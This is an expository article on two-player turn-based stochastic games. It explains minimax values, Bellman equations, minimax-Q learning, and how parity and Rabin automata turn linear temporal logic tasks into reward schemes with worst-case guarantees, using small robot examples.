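# Maximising the minimum expected return in two-player stochastic games, and what it guarantees about worst-case satisfaction probability

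## The game, the two players' strategies and the two things to maximise

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of a contest that unfolds in steps, where the players' choices and chance together determine what happens next. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have since used it. In the version most useful for control engineering, two players with opposed aims, a controller and an adversary, take turns. The controller might be the software that steers a robot. The adversary represents everything outside the controller's power that could go wrong, whether a hostile opponent or an unpredictable environment.

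The controller may want a high expected return or a high probability of carrying out a task, such as "keep patrolling this area and never enter that one". The return is a sum of numerical rewards in which later rewards count for less. The theory of maximising expected return is seventy years old and includes algorithms that learn by trial and error. People who build robots, however, often care about the probability of completing a task. Much recent work at the border of game theory and control therefore tries to turn this problem into one of maximising expected return, so that a strategy with the best guaranteed return also has the best guaranteed chance of success.

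### The game

A finite turn-based stochastic game has a finite set of states, a starting state s₀, and a finite set of actions A(s) for each state s. Some states belong to the controller and the rest to the adversary. The player who owns the current state s picks an action a from A(s), and the game then moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). Each state has a label listing the basic facts that hold there, such as "charging" or "corridor". Both players always know the current state. A play is an infinite sequence of states s₀ s₁ s₂ … in which each step has a positive probability under some available action.

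Computer scientists treat turn-based games as a special case of games in which both players move simultaneously, as *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* explains. If the adversary controls no states, a turn-based game is a Markov decision process, the usual model of a single decision-maker whose outcomes depend partly on chance.

In a small example game, the controller owns state c and the adversary owns state d. In c the controller can quit, which earns a reward of 5 and ends the game, or stay, which earns 1 and passes the move to the adversary in d. In d the adversary can return play to c, which gives the controller nothing, or end the game, which gives the controller 4. A finished game moves to a third state e and remains there forever with no further reward, so that every play is infinite. The game has no random moves, which keeps the arithmetic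 simple; adding them would only replace some of the numbers with averages.

### Strategies, with and without memory

A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind uses the whole history of play to choose an action, or to assign a probability to each available action. Even the small game above has infinitely many of these history-dependent strategies, because histories can grow without limit.

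A finite-memory strategy uses one of finitely many modes in place of the history. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines such a strategy by a finite set of modes, an initial mode, and two rules that use the current mode and state, one to update the mode and the other to pick an action. Both rules may randomise. A controller who stays on the first two visits to c and quits on the third needs three modes to count the visits.

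A strategy with only one mode is memoryless, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. A memoryless strategy is pure if it picks one action with certainty in each state. A finite game has finitely many pure memoryless strategies. In the example, the controller has two (always quit and always stay), and the adversary also has two (always return and always end).

### The return and its worst case

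Write R(s, a) for the reward that the controller receives on taking, or suffering, action a in state s. The return of a play is

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is strictly below 1. The rewards are bounded, so the sum is always finite. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, points out that γ has a second reading, as the probability that the game goes on after the current move. On that reading the expected return is the expected total of undiscounted rewards up to a random stopping time. Shapley's original games had the stopping built in: according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, every step carried some chance of termination, whatever the players did, so that play ended with probability 1 and expected payoffs stayed finite.

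The discount factor may also differ from state to state. Each reward is then multiplied by the discount factors of all the states that play has already passed through. Temporal-logic tasks will need this form.

Once both players have fixed their strategies, call them μ for the controller and ν for the adversary, the expected return from each state is a definite number. The worst-case value of a state s is

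V(s) = max over μ of min over ν of E[G from s under μ and ν].

The order of the maximum and minimum determines which player commits first. Here the controller commits to a strategy, knowing that the adversary will respond with the most damaging one. At a discount factor of 0.9, the four combinations of pure memoryless strategies in the small game give the following returns from c.

| Controller in c | Adversary always returns | Adversary always ends | Worst case |
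|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Stay | about 5.26 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

If the player stays and the adversary ends the game, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If the player always stays and the adversary always sends the game back, each round trip earns 1 and multiplies all later rewards by 0.9² = 0.81, so the return is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Quitting is better in the worst case, but it earns about 0.26 less than staying against an adversary who always sends the game back.

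The player accepts that loss in exchange for a guarantee, and an experiment by Littman gives some idea of how much the guarantee helps. He trained players for a simplified football game on a grid, some with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's choices, and some with a worst-case version of it. An ordinary learner trained against a random opponent won 99.4% of its games against that opponent. It won none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it, whereas the two worst-case learners won 35.0% and 37.5% against challengers of their own. The comparison somewhat overstates the worst-case method's advantage, because both players moved at once in this game and ordinary Q-learning cannot produce the randomised play that such games require. Still, the ordinary learner's record against the random opponent did not predict its results against the challenger.

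### The Bellman equations

Checking every pair of strategies is hopeless in a game of any size. The alternative is a set of equations that link the value of each state to the values of its successors. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, write them for turn-based games in the form

V(s) = max over a in A(s) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) ] if the controller moves in s,

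V(s) = min over a in A(s) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) ] if the adversary moves in s,

with the sums running over all next states s′. These are the Bellman equations, familiar from one-player problems, except that a minimum replaces the maximum wherever the adversary has the move. For the small game they read V(c) = max{5, 1 + 0.9 V(d)} and V(d) = min{0.9 V(c), 4}, with V(e) = 0. The solution is V(c) = 5 and V(d) = 4. In d, returning play would leave the controller with 4.5, so the adversary prefers to end the game.

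Discounting guarantees that the equations have exactly one solution. Suppose two guesses at the values differ by at most δ in every state. When we put each guess into the right-hand sides, averaging over next states cannot increase the difference and the factor γ shrinks it, so the two results for each action differ by at most γδ. Their maxima over actions also differ by at most γδ, and so do their minima. Applying the right-hand sides is therefore a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses to at most γ times its size. Because it leaves solutions unchanged, the difference between any two solutions must be zero, so there can be only one.

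The same argument gives a method of calculation called value iteration, which starts from any guess and applies the right-hand sides repeatedly. If c and d both start at 10, the first round gives 10 and 4, the second gives 5 and 4, and later rounds change nothing. In general, the largest error after k rounds is at most γᵏ times the largest initial error. *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) derives this bound for alternating games. The bound guarantees a tenfold reduction in error within 22 rounds at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.999 the same reduction may take about 2,300 rounds.

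The argument fails without discounting. For example, a state that leads only to itself, with reward 0, has the equation V = γV. The only solution is 0 when γ is below 1, but every number is a solution when γ equals 1. If discount factors vary between states, the contraction property still holds as long as they are all below a common bound less than 1.

### Why neither player needs memory

Suppose the controller follows the pure memoryless strategy that picks, in each of its states, an action achieving the maximum in the Bellman equations. In those states, the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state equals V(s). In the adversary's states, that sum is at least V(s) whatever the adversary does, because V(s) is the minimum over all the actions there. By induction, the expected discounted reward over the first n steps, plus γⁿ times the expected value of the state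 reached after them, is at least V(s₀). The γⁿ term tends to zero as n grows, so the controller's expected return is at least V(s₀).

This argument holds for any adversary, including one that randomises and uses the entire history. By the symmetric argument, an adversary who always picks a minimising action keeps the expected return to at most V(s₀), whatever strategy the controller uses. The solution of the Bellman equations is therefore the worst-case value, each player has an optimal strategy that is pure and memoryless, and the controller would gain nothing by seeing the adversary's strategy in advance. Sorin uses the same chain of inequalities for a wider class of games in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, and Qiao and Yao (2026) use it for the adversary's best replies in games without chance in *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex*.

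Sorin's version also covers nearly optimal choices. If each choice falls short of the best by at most ε, the whole strategy falls short by at most ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.999.

Shapley's 1953 theorem is more general than the turn-based result because it covers discounted games in which both players choose at the same time. It gives each player an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state, but that strategy may have to randomise, as in rock, paper, scissors. Randomising is unnecessary when players take turns, because no random mixture of actions is better for the player to move than the best single action.

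Finding these simple optima can still take a long time. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration*, observe that no known algorithm solves all turn-based stochastic games in polynomial time, although known methods solve discounted ones in time polynomial in the number of states and 1/(1 − γ). The dependence on 1/(1 − γ) matters because reward schemes for temporal-logic tasks typically come with guarantees that hold as the discount factors approach 1. A popular alternative to value iteration is strategy iteration, which repeatedly improves the controller's strategy and recomputes the adversary's best reply after each change. Qiao and Yao constructed games with 6k + 6 states and no random moves in which one standard rule for selecting the next change makes 2^(k+1) − k − 2 changes from a certain starting strategy. For k = 10, this is 2,036 changes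 in a game of 66 states.

### Tasks in linear temporal logic

Some tasks are easier to express in words than as rewards. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such requirements on infinite plays. Its formulas combine the basic facts in the labels with "not", "and", "next" and "until". "Next p" holds if p holds one step later. "p until q" holds if q holds at some step, now or later, and p holds at every step before it. The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually p" stands for "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never occurs.

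Bozkurt and colleagues mention several everyday robot tasks in their 2021 paper, and three of them translate as follows.

- "Go to the entrance first and then to the workspace" becomes: (not workspace) until entrance, and eventually workspace.
- "If the battery is low, go to the charger" becomes: always (if low battery, then eventually charger).
- "Keep monitoring a region while avoiding the danger zones" becomes: always eventually region, and always not danger.

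In the monitoring task, "always eventually" means infinitely often, because at every point of the play another visit still lies ahead. The reverse order, "eventually always region", is stronger because it requires the robot to stay in the region permanently from some moment on.

When both players' strategies are fixed, the satisfaction probability of a formula is the probability that the resulting random play satisfies it. As with the expected return, the worst-case version takes the minimum over adversary strategies for each controller strategy, then the maximum over controller strategies.

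The two objectives can require opposite actions in the same game. Suppose the task in the small game is "eventually d". A controller who stays completes the task on the first move, so the satisfaction probability is 1 whatever the adversary does. A controller who quits never sees d, so the satisfaction probability is 0. Yet quitting gives the best worst-case return, because the rewards are unrelated to the formula.

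The two objectives also differ in how much memory a strategy needs. Imagine a corridor with the entrance at one end and the workspace at the other, each leading back to the corridor, and a robot that starts in the corridor with the first task on the list. A pure memoryless strategy always turns the same way, so the robot either never reaches the workspace or goes there too early, and the task always fails. A memoryless strategy that turns towards the entrance with probability p, where 0 < p < 1, succeeds with probability p. To succeed with certainty, the robot must keep track of whether it has been to the entrance, and two modes are enough for that. Finite memory suffices for every LTL task in these games, as Bozkurt and colleagues note, but the memoryless strategies that are optimal for discounted returns may not be good enough.

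### Parity automata and recurrent classes

A deterministic parity automaton makes explicit what the controller has to keep track of for a given formula. The automaton has finitely many states of its own and reads the labels of a play one after another. Its current state and the label it reads determine its next state. Each step of the automaton has a colour, a whole number from 0 to κ − 1, where κ is the number of colours. The automaton accepts the play if the largest colour among the steps that occur infinitely often is odd. Every LTL formula has an automaton of this type that accepts exactly the plays satisfying the formula.

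An automaton with one state is enough for "always eventually region". A step gets colour 1 if its label contains "region" and colour 0 otherwise, so the largest recurring colour is 1 exactly when the robot keeps returning to the region. For "eventually always region", steps outside the region get colour 2 instead of 0. The automaton still accepts if there are only finitely many such steps, but if they recur for ever, the largest recurring colour is 2, which is even, so it rejects. The battery formula needs two states to record whether a request is open. A low battery away from the charger opens a request, and a visit to the charger closes it. Steps that leave a request open get colour 0 and all others get colour 1, so the automaton rejects exactly the plays in which some request stays open for ever.

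Acceptance depends only on the states that a play visits infinitely often, which makes satisfaction probabilities easier to calculate. When both players use memoryless strategies, the game becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states with fixed probabilities. If the chain is finite, then with probability 1 a play eventually enters a recurrent class, which is a set of states that the play never leaves and each of which it visits infinitely often. In the product game, an enlarged game whose states also record the current state of the automaton, each state has a colour. A recurrent class is accepting if its largest colour is odd and rejecting if it is even. The satisfaction probability is the probability of reaching an accepting class.

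In the small game with the task "always eventually c", a single-state automaton gives colour 1 to c and colour 0 to the other states. If the controller always stays and the adversary always returns, c and d form an accepting class, and the satisfaction probability is 1. If the adversary ends the game instead, play settles in e, a rejecting class of one state, and the probability is 0.

### From rewards to probabilities

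When the transition probabilities are unknown, the controller has to learn from experience, and the standard algorithm for this is Littman's minimax-Q. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the worst-case return after action a in state s. In a turn-based game, each observed move from s to s′ with reward r changes the estimate to (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ V(s′)]. Here V(s′) is the largest of the estimates for s′ if the controller moves there and the smallest if the adversary does, and the step size α sets the weight of the new observation. Littman and Szepesvári proved that with γ below 1 the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if next states follow the game's actual transition probabilities, observed rewards have the right mean and a finite variance, and the step sizes for each state-action pair have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. A step size of 1/n at the nth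 update of a pair meets the last condition, provided that every pair is updated infinitely often. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2020) stress in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* that the players need not play well during learning, as long as they keep trying every action in every state. *A Multi-Step Minimax Q-learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) ensures this by assuming that the exploring strategy gives every action a positive probability and keeps every part of the game reachable.

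Minimax-Q uses a reward after every move, but an LTL formula doesn't define one. Whether a play satisfies "always eventually region" depends on the whole infinite play, because any finite prefix can continue in a way that satisfies the formula or in a way that violates it. With bounded rewards and a fixed discount factor γ below 1, however, everything after the first n steps can change the discounted return by at most a constant multiple of γⁿ. The return therefore cannot equal 1 on all satisfying plays and 0 on all others. At best, expected returns rank the strategies correctly, or approach the satisfaction probabilities as some parameter of the rewards tends to a limit.

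The obvious reward scheme fails even this weaker test. It gives the robot a reward of 1 − γ at every step it spends in the region and nothing elsewhere, which keeps the return between 0 and 1. A robot that starts in the region and is there at every second step satisfies the formula with certainty, and its return is 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.53 at γ = 0.9. Suppose the robot could instead go through a door that leads it to stay in the region forever with probability 0.6 and locks it out forever with probability 0.4. Going through the door satisfies the formula with probability only 0.6, but the expected return is close to 0.6 when γ is close to 1, so a learner that maximises the return will choose the door. Raising γ further does not help, because the reliable robot's return then tends to 0.5, the fraction of time it spends in the region.

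## A charging robot: how an enlarged game supplies memory

Rewards depend only on the current state and action, so a reward scheme for a temporal-logic task can work only if the states record enough of the past. The usual method is to enlarge the game with the states of an automaton for the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues illustrate the construction with a five-state game, small enough to solve by hand, in which a pure adversary needs memory to do the most damage.

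### The robot and its task

A robot starts at an entrance and wants to reach a charging station. Only two of the five states offer a real choice.

| State | Labels | Who chooses | Actions and next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | none | controller | go down: charger (on) with probability 0.9, entrance with 0.1; go up: charger (on) with probability 0.9, stuck with 0.1 |
| Charger (on) | charging, working | adversary | turn off: charger (off); move: workspace |
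| Charger (off) | charging | no choice | turn on: charger (on) |
| Workspace | working | no choice | go back: charger (on) |
| Stuck | charging | no choice | stay: stuck |

The robot's task is "eventually always working and always eventually charging, or eventually always charging". From some moment on, it must either work without a break while charging again and again, or charge without a break.

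In the simpler task "eventually always charging", a robot that keeps going down reaches the charger with probability 1, but an adversary who always chooses "move" then sends it to the workspace at every second step. The robot does not charge there, so the satisfaction probability is 0. Going up is better because the robot gets stuck at the charger with probability 0.1, and a stuck robot charges for ever. In this task, an adversary with one fixed action is enough to make going down fail.

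Neither fixed action prevents the robot from satisfying the full task. If the adversary always chooses "move", the robot works at every step and charges at every second step. If the adversary always chooses "turn off", the robot charges at every step. But an adversary who alternates between the two actions makes the robot repeatedly charge without working at some steps and work without charging at others, so neither half of the task is ever satisfied. The satisfaction probabilities are as follows.

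| Controller at the entrance | Always turn off | Always move | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go down | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go up | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The worst-case value of the game is 0.1. Going up guarantees 0.1 against any adversary, because no adversary can interfere with a stuck robot. No other strategy guarantees more against the alternating adversary, because the robot always leaves the entrance when it goes up and so can go up only once.

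Someone who tests the controller only against pure memoryless adversaries will therefore give both actions a perfect score. The actual guarantee is a tenth of that score for going up and zero for going down. Bozkurt and colleagues warn more generally that a strategy that does well against a weak adversary may have no chance against one that plays optimally.

The restriction to pure strategies matters here. A memoryless adversary who tosses a coin at each visit to the charger also defeats "go down", because both actions then occur infinitely often with probability 1. But randomising does not always replace memory. It did not for the corridor robot, which had to visit the entrance before the workspace.

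### An automaton for the task

A deterministic parity automaton for this task needs only two states, qC and qW. In qC it checks whether the robot keeps charging, and in qW whether it keeps working. The automaton starts in qW and works as follows.

| Label | In qC | In qW |
|---|---|---|
| charging and working | colour 1, stay | colour 1, stay |
| charging only | colour 1, stay | colour 2, go to qC |
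| working only | colour 2, go to qW | colour 0, stay |
| neither | colour 2, go to qW | colour 2, stay |

The automaton accepts if colour 1 occurs infinitely often and colour 2 only finitely often. If it accepts a play, it never changes state after the last step of colour 2. If it stays in qC, every later label contains "charging", so the second half of the task holds. If it stays in qW, every later label contains "working", and the robot also charges at each of the infinitely many steps of colour 1, so the first half holds.

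Conversely, suppose that the robot charges at every step from some moment on. If the automaton is in qC at that moment, it stays there with colour 1. If it is in qW, it either stays with colour 1 for ever or moves to qC after a single step of colour 2. The argument for a robot that eventually always works and keeps returning to the charger is similar: at most one more step of colour 2 occurs, and colour 1 recurs. The automaton therefore accepts exactly the right plays. (A preprint by Bozkurt and colleagues gives the steps between the two states colour 3 and calls 3 an even number. The journal version has 2.)

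It is important that the automaton is deterministic, because a nondeterministic automaton may guess how a play will continue, and the adversary can respond to the guess. For example, every play satisfies the requirement "eventually always charging, or always eventually not charging". A nondeterministic automaton for this requirement might accept only if the controller correctly announces at some point which of the two will happen. Once the robot is at the charger, the adversary can choose "move" if the controller announces "always charging from now on", and can choose "turn off" forever if the controller announces the opposite. The automaton also does not accept if the controller never makes an announcement. The worst-case probability from the charger would therefore be 0 instead of the correct value of 1.

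Automata that stop guessing after finitely many steps are good enough for Markov decision processes, but Bozkurt (2024) points out in *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that even these do not work for stochastic games.

### The product game

A state of the product game is a pair ⟨s, q⟩ of a game state and an automaton state. The player who owns s also owns ⟨s, q⟩ and has the same actions there. L(s) is the label of s, and δ(q, L(s)) is the state the automaton moves to when it reads that label in q. After action a in ⟨s, q⟩, the product game moves to ⟨s′, δ(q, L(s))⟩ with probability P(s, a, s′), for each state s′ of the original game.

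The colour of ⟨s, q⟩ is the colour of the step the automaton takes from q on reading L(s), so the automaton reads the label of the state the play is leaving. An explanatory sentence in the paper says that it reads the label of the state the play is entering, but the colours and transitions in the robot example fit only the rule given here.

The robot's product game has ten states. The play can reach only nine of them, because the robot is never at the entrance while the automaton is in qC. The charger (on) now appears twice, so a pure memoryless adversary can choose "turn off" in ⟨charger (on), qW⟩ and "move" in ⟨charger (on), qC⟩. If the robot goes down and reaches the charger at once, the play runs as follows.

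| Step | Game state | Automaton state | Colour | Action | Next automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | entrance | qW | 2 | go down | qW |
| 1 | charger (on) | qW | 1 | turn off | qW |
| 2 | charger (off) | qW | 2 | turn on | qC |
| 3 | charger (on) | qC | 1 | move | qC |
| 4 | workspace | qC | 2 | go back | qW |

Steps 1 to 4 then repeat forever. The states they visit form a recurrent class, which is rejecting because its largest colour is 2. The adversary's three other pure memoryless strategies in the product game all lead to accepting classes. For example, if it chooses "turn off" in both states, play settles in the charger states paired with qC, which all have colour 1.

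To use the successful strategy in the original game, the adversary keeps the automaton's state as its mode. It starts in mode qW, and after each visit to a state s it updates its mode from q to δ(q, L(s)). At the charger, it turns the robot off if the mode is qW and moves it if the mode is qC. This is the alternating strategy from before, because the mode changes each time the robot passes through the switched-off charger or the workspace.

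The controller needs no memory in this game, because its only real choice comes at the entrance, always in mode qW. In the corridor game it does need memory, because it must turn first towards the entrance and later towards the workspace. An automaton for "entrance first, then workspace" can have four states: nothing visited yet, entrance visited, task done, and task failed. Its steps have colour 1 once the task is done and colour 0 otherwise. In the product game, a memoryless controller turns towards the entrance when the corridor is paired with "nothing visited yet" and towards the workspace when it is paired with "entrance visited". The strategy this induces in the corridor game succeeds with certainty.

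### Why the probabilities are equal

Let s₀ s₁ s₂ … be a play of the original game. Let q₀ be the automaton's initial state, and let qₜ₊₁ = δ(qₜ, L(sₜ)) for each t. Since the automaton is deterministic, this gives exactly one sequence of automaton states, and ⟨s₀, q₀⟩ ⟨s₁, q₁⟩ … is a play of the product game. Deleting the automaton states gives back the original play, so the plays of the two games correspond one to one. The colour of ⟨sₜ, qₜ⟩ is the colour of the automaton's step at time t. The largest recurring colour in the product play is therefore odd exactly when the automaton accepts, which happens exactly when the original play satisfies the formula.

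Fix a strategy for each player in the product game, and let both players use the induced strategies in the original game. In state sₜ and mode qₜ, an induced strategy picks each action with the same probability as the product strategy does in ⟨sₜ, qₜ⟩. The random moves also have the same probabilities in both games. The probability of any finite beginning of a play depends only on these probabilities, so it is the same in both games. The probabilities of finite beginnings determine the probability of every event that concerns whole plays, so the satisfaction probabilities are also equal.

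An adversary in the original game may use the whole history, not just the automaton's state. Each history in one game determines the corresponding history in the other, so any history-dependent strategy in either game can also be used in the other. The two games therefore have the same worst-case value. If a memoryless controller strategy is optimal against every adversary in the product game, the strategy it induces in the original game is optimal against every adversary there.

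### Why parity conditions need no memory

The transfer is useful only if the product game has a memoryless optimum. It always does, because both players have pure memoryless optimal strategies in every finite stochastic game with a parity condition, as *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) recalls. The success probability the controller can secure and the failure probability the adversary can secure then add up to 1, and in the robot game they are 0.1 and 0.9. Such a strategy may still be hard to find. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) notes that no polynomial-time algorithm is known even for parity games without chance.

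The result is easiest to see when the controller plays alone. Whatever the controller does, with probability 1 the states that the play visits infinitely often form a set in which it can keep the play forever and get from any state to any other. If the largest colour in such a set is odd, the controller can choose in each state an action that may bring the play closer to that colour. This rule is pure and memoryless, and with probability 1 the play then reaches the colour infinitely often. Outside these sets, the controller maximises the probability of reaching one of them, which also requires no memory. The same argument with even colours works for an adversary who plays alone.

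A general theorem then covers the case of two players. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (Dantam and Mayr, 2026) states that if each player has pure memoryless optimal strategies in all games where only that player makes choices, then both players have them in all two-player games.

A different theorem helps explain why the robot's adversary needed memory before we enlarged the game. An objective is shift-invariant if changing a finite beginning of a play never affects the outcome. It is submixing if cutting two plays into finite pieces and interleaving them never gives the controller a better outcome than the better of the two plays. *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional* (2014) proves that the controller has a pure memoryless optimal strategy in every finite game whose objective has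 both properties. Roughly speaking, a controller who sometimes picks action a and sometimes action b in the same state is interleaving a play that uses only a there with one that uses only b, so it can do at least as well by always picking the better action.

With a parity condition, the largest recurring colour of the interleaved play is the larger of the two plays' largest recurring colours. So if both plays satisfy the condition, or both fail it, the interleaved play does the same. Neither player gains by switching between actions.

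The robot's task behaves differently on the original labels. A play that alternates between the charger's "on" and "off" states satisfies the task, and so does a play that alternates between the charger and the workspace. Interleaving them gives the failing play that the alternating adversary produces. But interleaving two failing plays cannot produce a satisfying one. If an interleaved play eventually always charges, so do both of its parts. If it eventually always works and keeps charging, both parts eventually always work, and at least one of them charges infinitely often. For this task, then, the controller needs no memory in any finite turn-based game, but the adversary may need it.

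*Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) gives a matching result for games without chance. A player who has to meet two parity conditions at once has an optimal strategy with finite memory, and the opponent has an optimal memoryless strategy. Each half of the robot's task is a parity condition on the labels, and the adversary has to violate both.

### From one player to two

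Results about memory do not always carry over so cheaply from one player to two. Dantam and Mayr examine a theorem by Gimbert and Kelmendi for shift-invariant objectives in which two successes never interleave into a failure. If the controller has finite-memory optimal strategies whenever it plays alone, the theorem says, it also has them against an adversary. The proof constructs a controller that remembers the adversary's latest choice in each of the adversary's states. The controller also sets aside memory for a best reply to every pure memoryless adversary. If the adversary has k states with at most d choices in each, and each best reply needs p bits of memory, the total is about

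k ⌈log₂ d⌉ + dᵏ p bits.

For k = 10 and d = 2, this is 10 bits (1,024 modes) when p = 0 and 1,034 bits (2¹⁰³⁴ modes) when p = 1.

Some of this growth is unavoidable. Dantam and Mayr construct games with 6k states and no random transitions, in which the adversary makes k two-way choices and the controller must then copy them to keep 2k different long-run average rewards positive. A controller playing alone can achieve this kind of objective without memory if it randomises, but against the adversary it needs at least 2ᵏ memory modes to succeed with certainty, even if it randomises and hides its memory.

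Another of their games combines a single average reward with a parity condition. In each round, the adversary picks a level j from 1 to n, which subtracts 2j − 1 from the controller's reward and produces colour 2j + 1. The controller then picks a level i, which adds 2i to its reward and produces colour 2i. The controller succeeds if its average reward is positive and the largest recurring colour is odd. Suppose the adversary always picks the same j. If the controller always picks a lower level, its average reward is at most −1 per round. If it keeps picking a higher level, the largest recurring colour is even. If it always copies j, its average reward is 1 per round and the largest colour is 2j + 1, but it must remember j until its turn. With fewer than n memory modes, its worst-case probability of success is 0.

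The theorem about memoryless strategies also fails without the word "pure". Dantam and Mayr describe a shift-invariant objective for which each player has an optimal memoryless randomised strategy when playing alone, but the controller needs infinite memory in a two-player game without chance. Parity conditions require none of this extra memory because pure memoryless strategies are already optimal for each player alone.

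The product construction is a case of a general principle. *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games* (2021) shows that a player has optimal strategies based on a given memory structure in all games of a class exactly when the player has memoryless optimal strategies in the games of that class that already have the structure built in. For an LTL task, the automaton is such a structure, and it is the same for every game.

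Finite memory may no longer be enough if the controller must also meet a second requirement on every possible play, including plays of probability zero. In *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, Yamauchi and Tei (2026) give an example in which the controller can keep tossing a coin until it succeeds, but must eventually stop even if it never does. Stopping after N failures gives a success probability of 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, which can be arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal to it. They also cite a one-player game in which every finite-memory strategy that meets the second requirement succeeds with probability 0, while a strategy with infinite memory succeeds with probability 1.

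### How much memory a formula can require

An induced strategy never needs more modes than the automaton has states, however large the game is. It may need fewer. The automaton for the corridor task has four states, but two modes are enough. However, the automaton can be enormous even for a fairly short formula.

In one game, the adversary shows the controller a series of n-bit words, one bit at a time. At some point it shows one more word as a question, and the controller must say whether that word has appeared before. A controller that remembers all the words can always answer correctly. For any two different sets of words the adversary might have shown, some word belongs to only one. The correct answer for that word depends on which set was shown, so the controller must be in different modes after the two sets. There are 2ⁿ words and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) sets, so the controller needs at least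 256 modes for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. Randomising does not help if the controller must be right with probability 1, because no mode can then be possible after both sets.

An LTL formula can express this task by comparing the question with an earlier word bit by bit. Comparing the i-th bits takes about i nested "next" operators, so the formula's length grows in proportion to n². Any deterministic parity automaton for the formula must have at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, since a smaller one would give the controller a successful strategy with fewer modes than the task requires. Standard translations keep the number of states at most doubly exponential in the formula's length, so this growth is close to the worst possible. Many everyday requirements need far fewer states. The rule that a robot with a low battery must eventually go to the charger needs only two, so the product game is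 at most twice the size of the original.

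## One accepting pair: an exact result and a lower bound

The reward scheme that Bozkurt and colleagues proposed for games in 2020 uses Rabin automata instead of parity automata. The two differ only in their rule for accepting a play. When the rule for a task has its simplest form, a single accepting pair, the returns approach the satisfaction probabilities, and the controller can learn an optimal strategy. For other tasks, the scheme guarantees only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, and this bound can be 0 even in a game that the controller is certain to win.

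### Rabin conditions

The rule comes from Michael Rabin's work on automata that read infinite trees (Di Stasio and Vardi, 2026, *Rabin Games Revisited*). It consists of k pairs of sets of states, (C₁, B₁) to (Cₖ, Bₖ). A play satisfies pair i if it visits Bᵢ infinitely often and Cᵢ only finitely often. The automaton accepts a play if it satisfies at least one pair.

For the task "always eventually b, or eventually always d", Bozkurt and colleagues give an automaton with three states that record the latest label. It moves to q₁ if the label contains b, to q₂ if the label contains d but not b, and to q₀ if it contains neither. One accepting pair has B = {q₁} and an empty C, so a play satisfies it if b occurs infinitely often. The other has B = {q₂} and C = {q₀}. If b occurs only finitely often, a play can satisfy this pair only if d holds at every step from some point on.

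The product game works as before, with each product state belonging to Bᵢ or Cᵢ if its automaton state does. With only one pair, the Rabin condition is also a parity condition with three colours: 2 for states in C, 1 for states in B and 0 for the rest. The largest recurring colour is 1 exactly when B recurs and C does not. Both players therefore have pure memoryless optimal strategies.

### Three discount factors

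For a single pair, the controller receives a reward of 1 − γ_B at each visit to B and nothing elsewhere. The discount factor is γ_B in B, γ_C in C and γ in neutral states, with 0 < γ_C < γ_B < γ < 1. All three tend to 1, but at different speeds:

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0 and (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_C) → 0.

One way to meet these conditions is to choose a small ε and set γ_C = 1 − ε, γ_B = 1 − ε² and γ = 1 − ε³.

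We can read the discount factors as probabilities that play continues. Play then stops with probability ε at each visit to C, ε² at each visit to B and ε³ at each visit to a neutral state. The reward at a visit to B equals the probability of stopping there, so the expected return is the probability that play stops in B, and therefore lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose both players use memoryless strategies, so that play settles in a recurrent class. There are three cases.

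- If the class contains no state of B or C, the return from it is 0, because play can never stop in B.
- If it contains states of B but none of C, play can stop only in B or in a neutral state. Let n be the average number of steps that play spends elsewhere between visits to a given B state. The return from that state is at least 1/(1 + nε), which tends to 1.
- If it contains a state of C, stopping there is far more likely than stopping in B. Let m be the average time between visits to that state. The return from it is at most mε, which tends to 0.

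In each case the limit is 1 if the class satisfies the pair and 0 if it does not. The moves before play settles make little difference. If they number ℓ on average, the probability of stopping during them is at most ℓε, which also tends to 0. The expected return therefore tends to the probability of settling in an accepting class, which is the satisfaction probability. Bozkurt and colleagues prove the same limit by bounding the return from both sides. (One of their inequalities fails at states in C, but replacing γ with γ_C there repairs the proof.)

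The robot that visits its region at every second step had a return close to 0.5 with a single discount factor. Its return is now about 0.99 at ε = 0.01.

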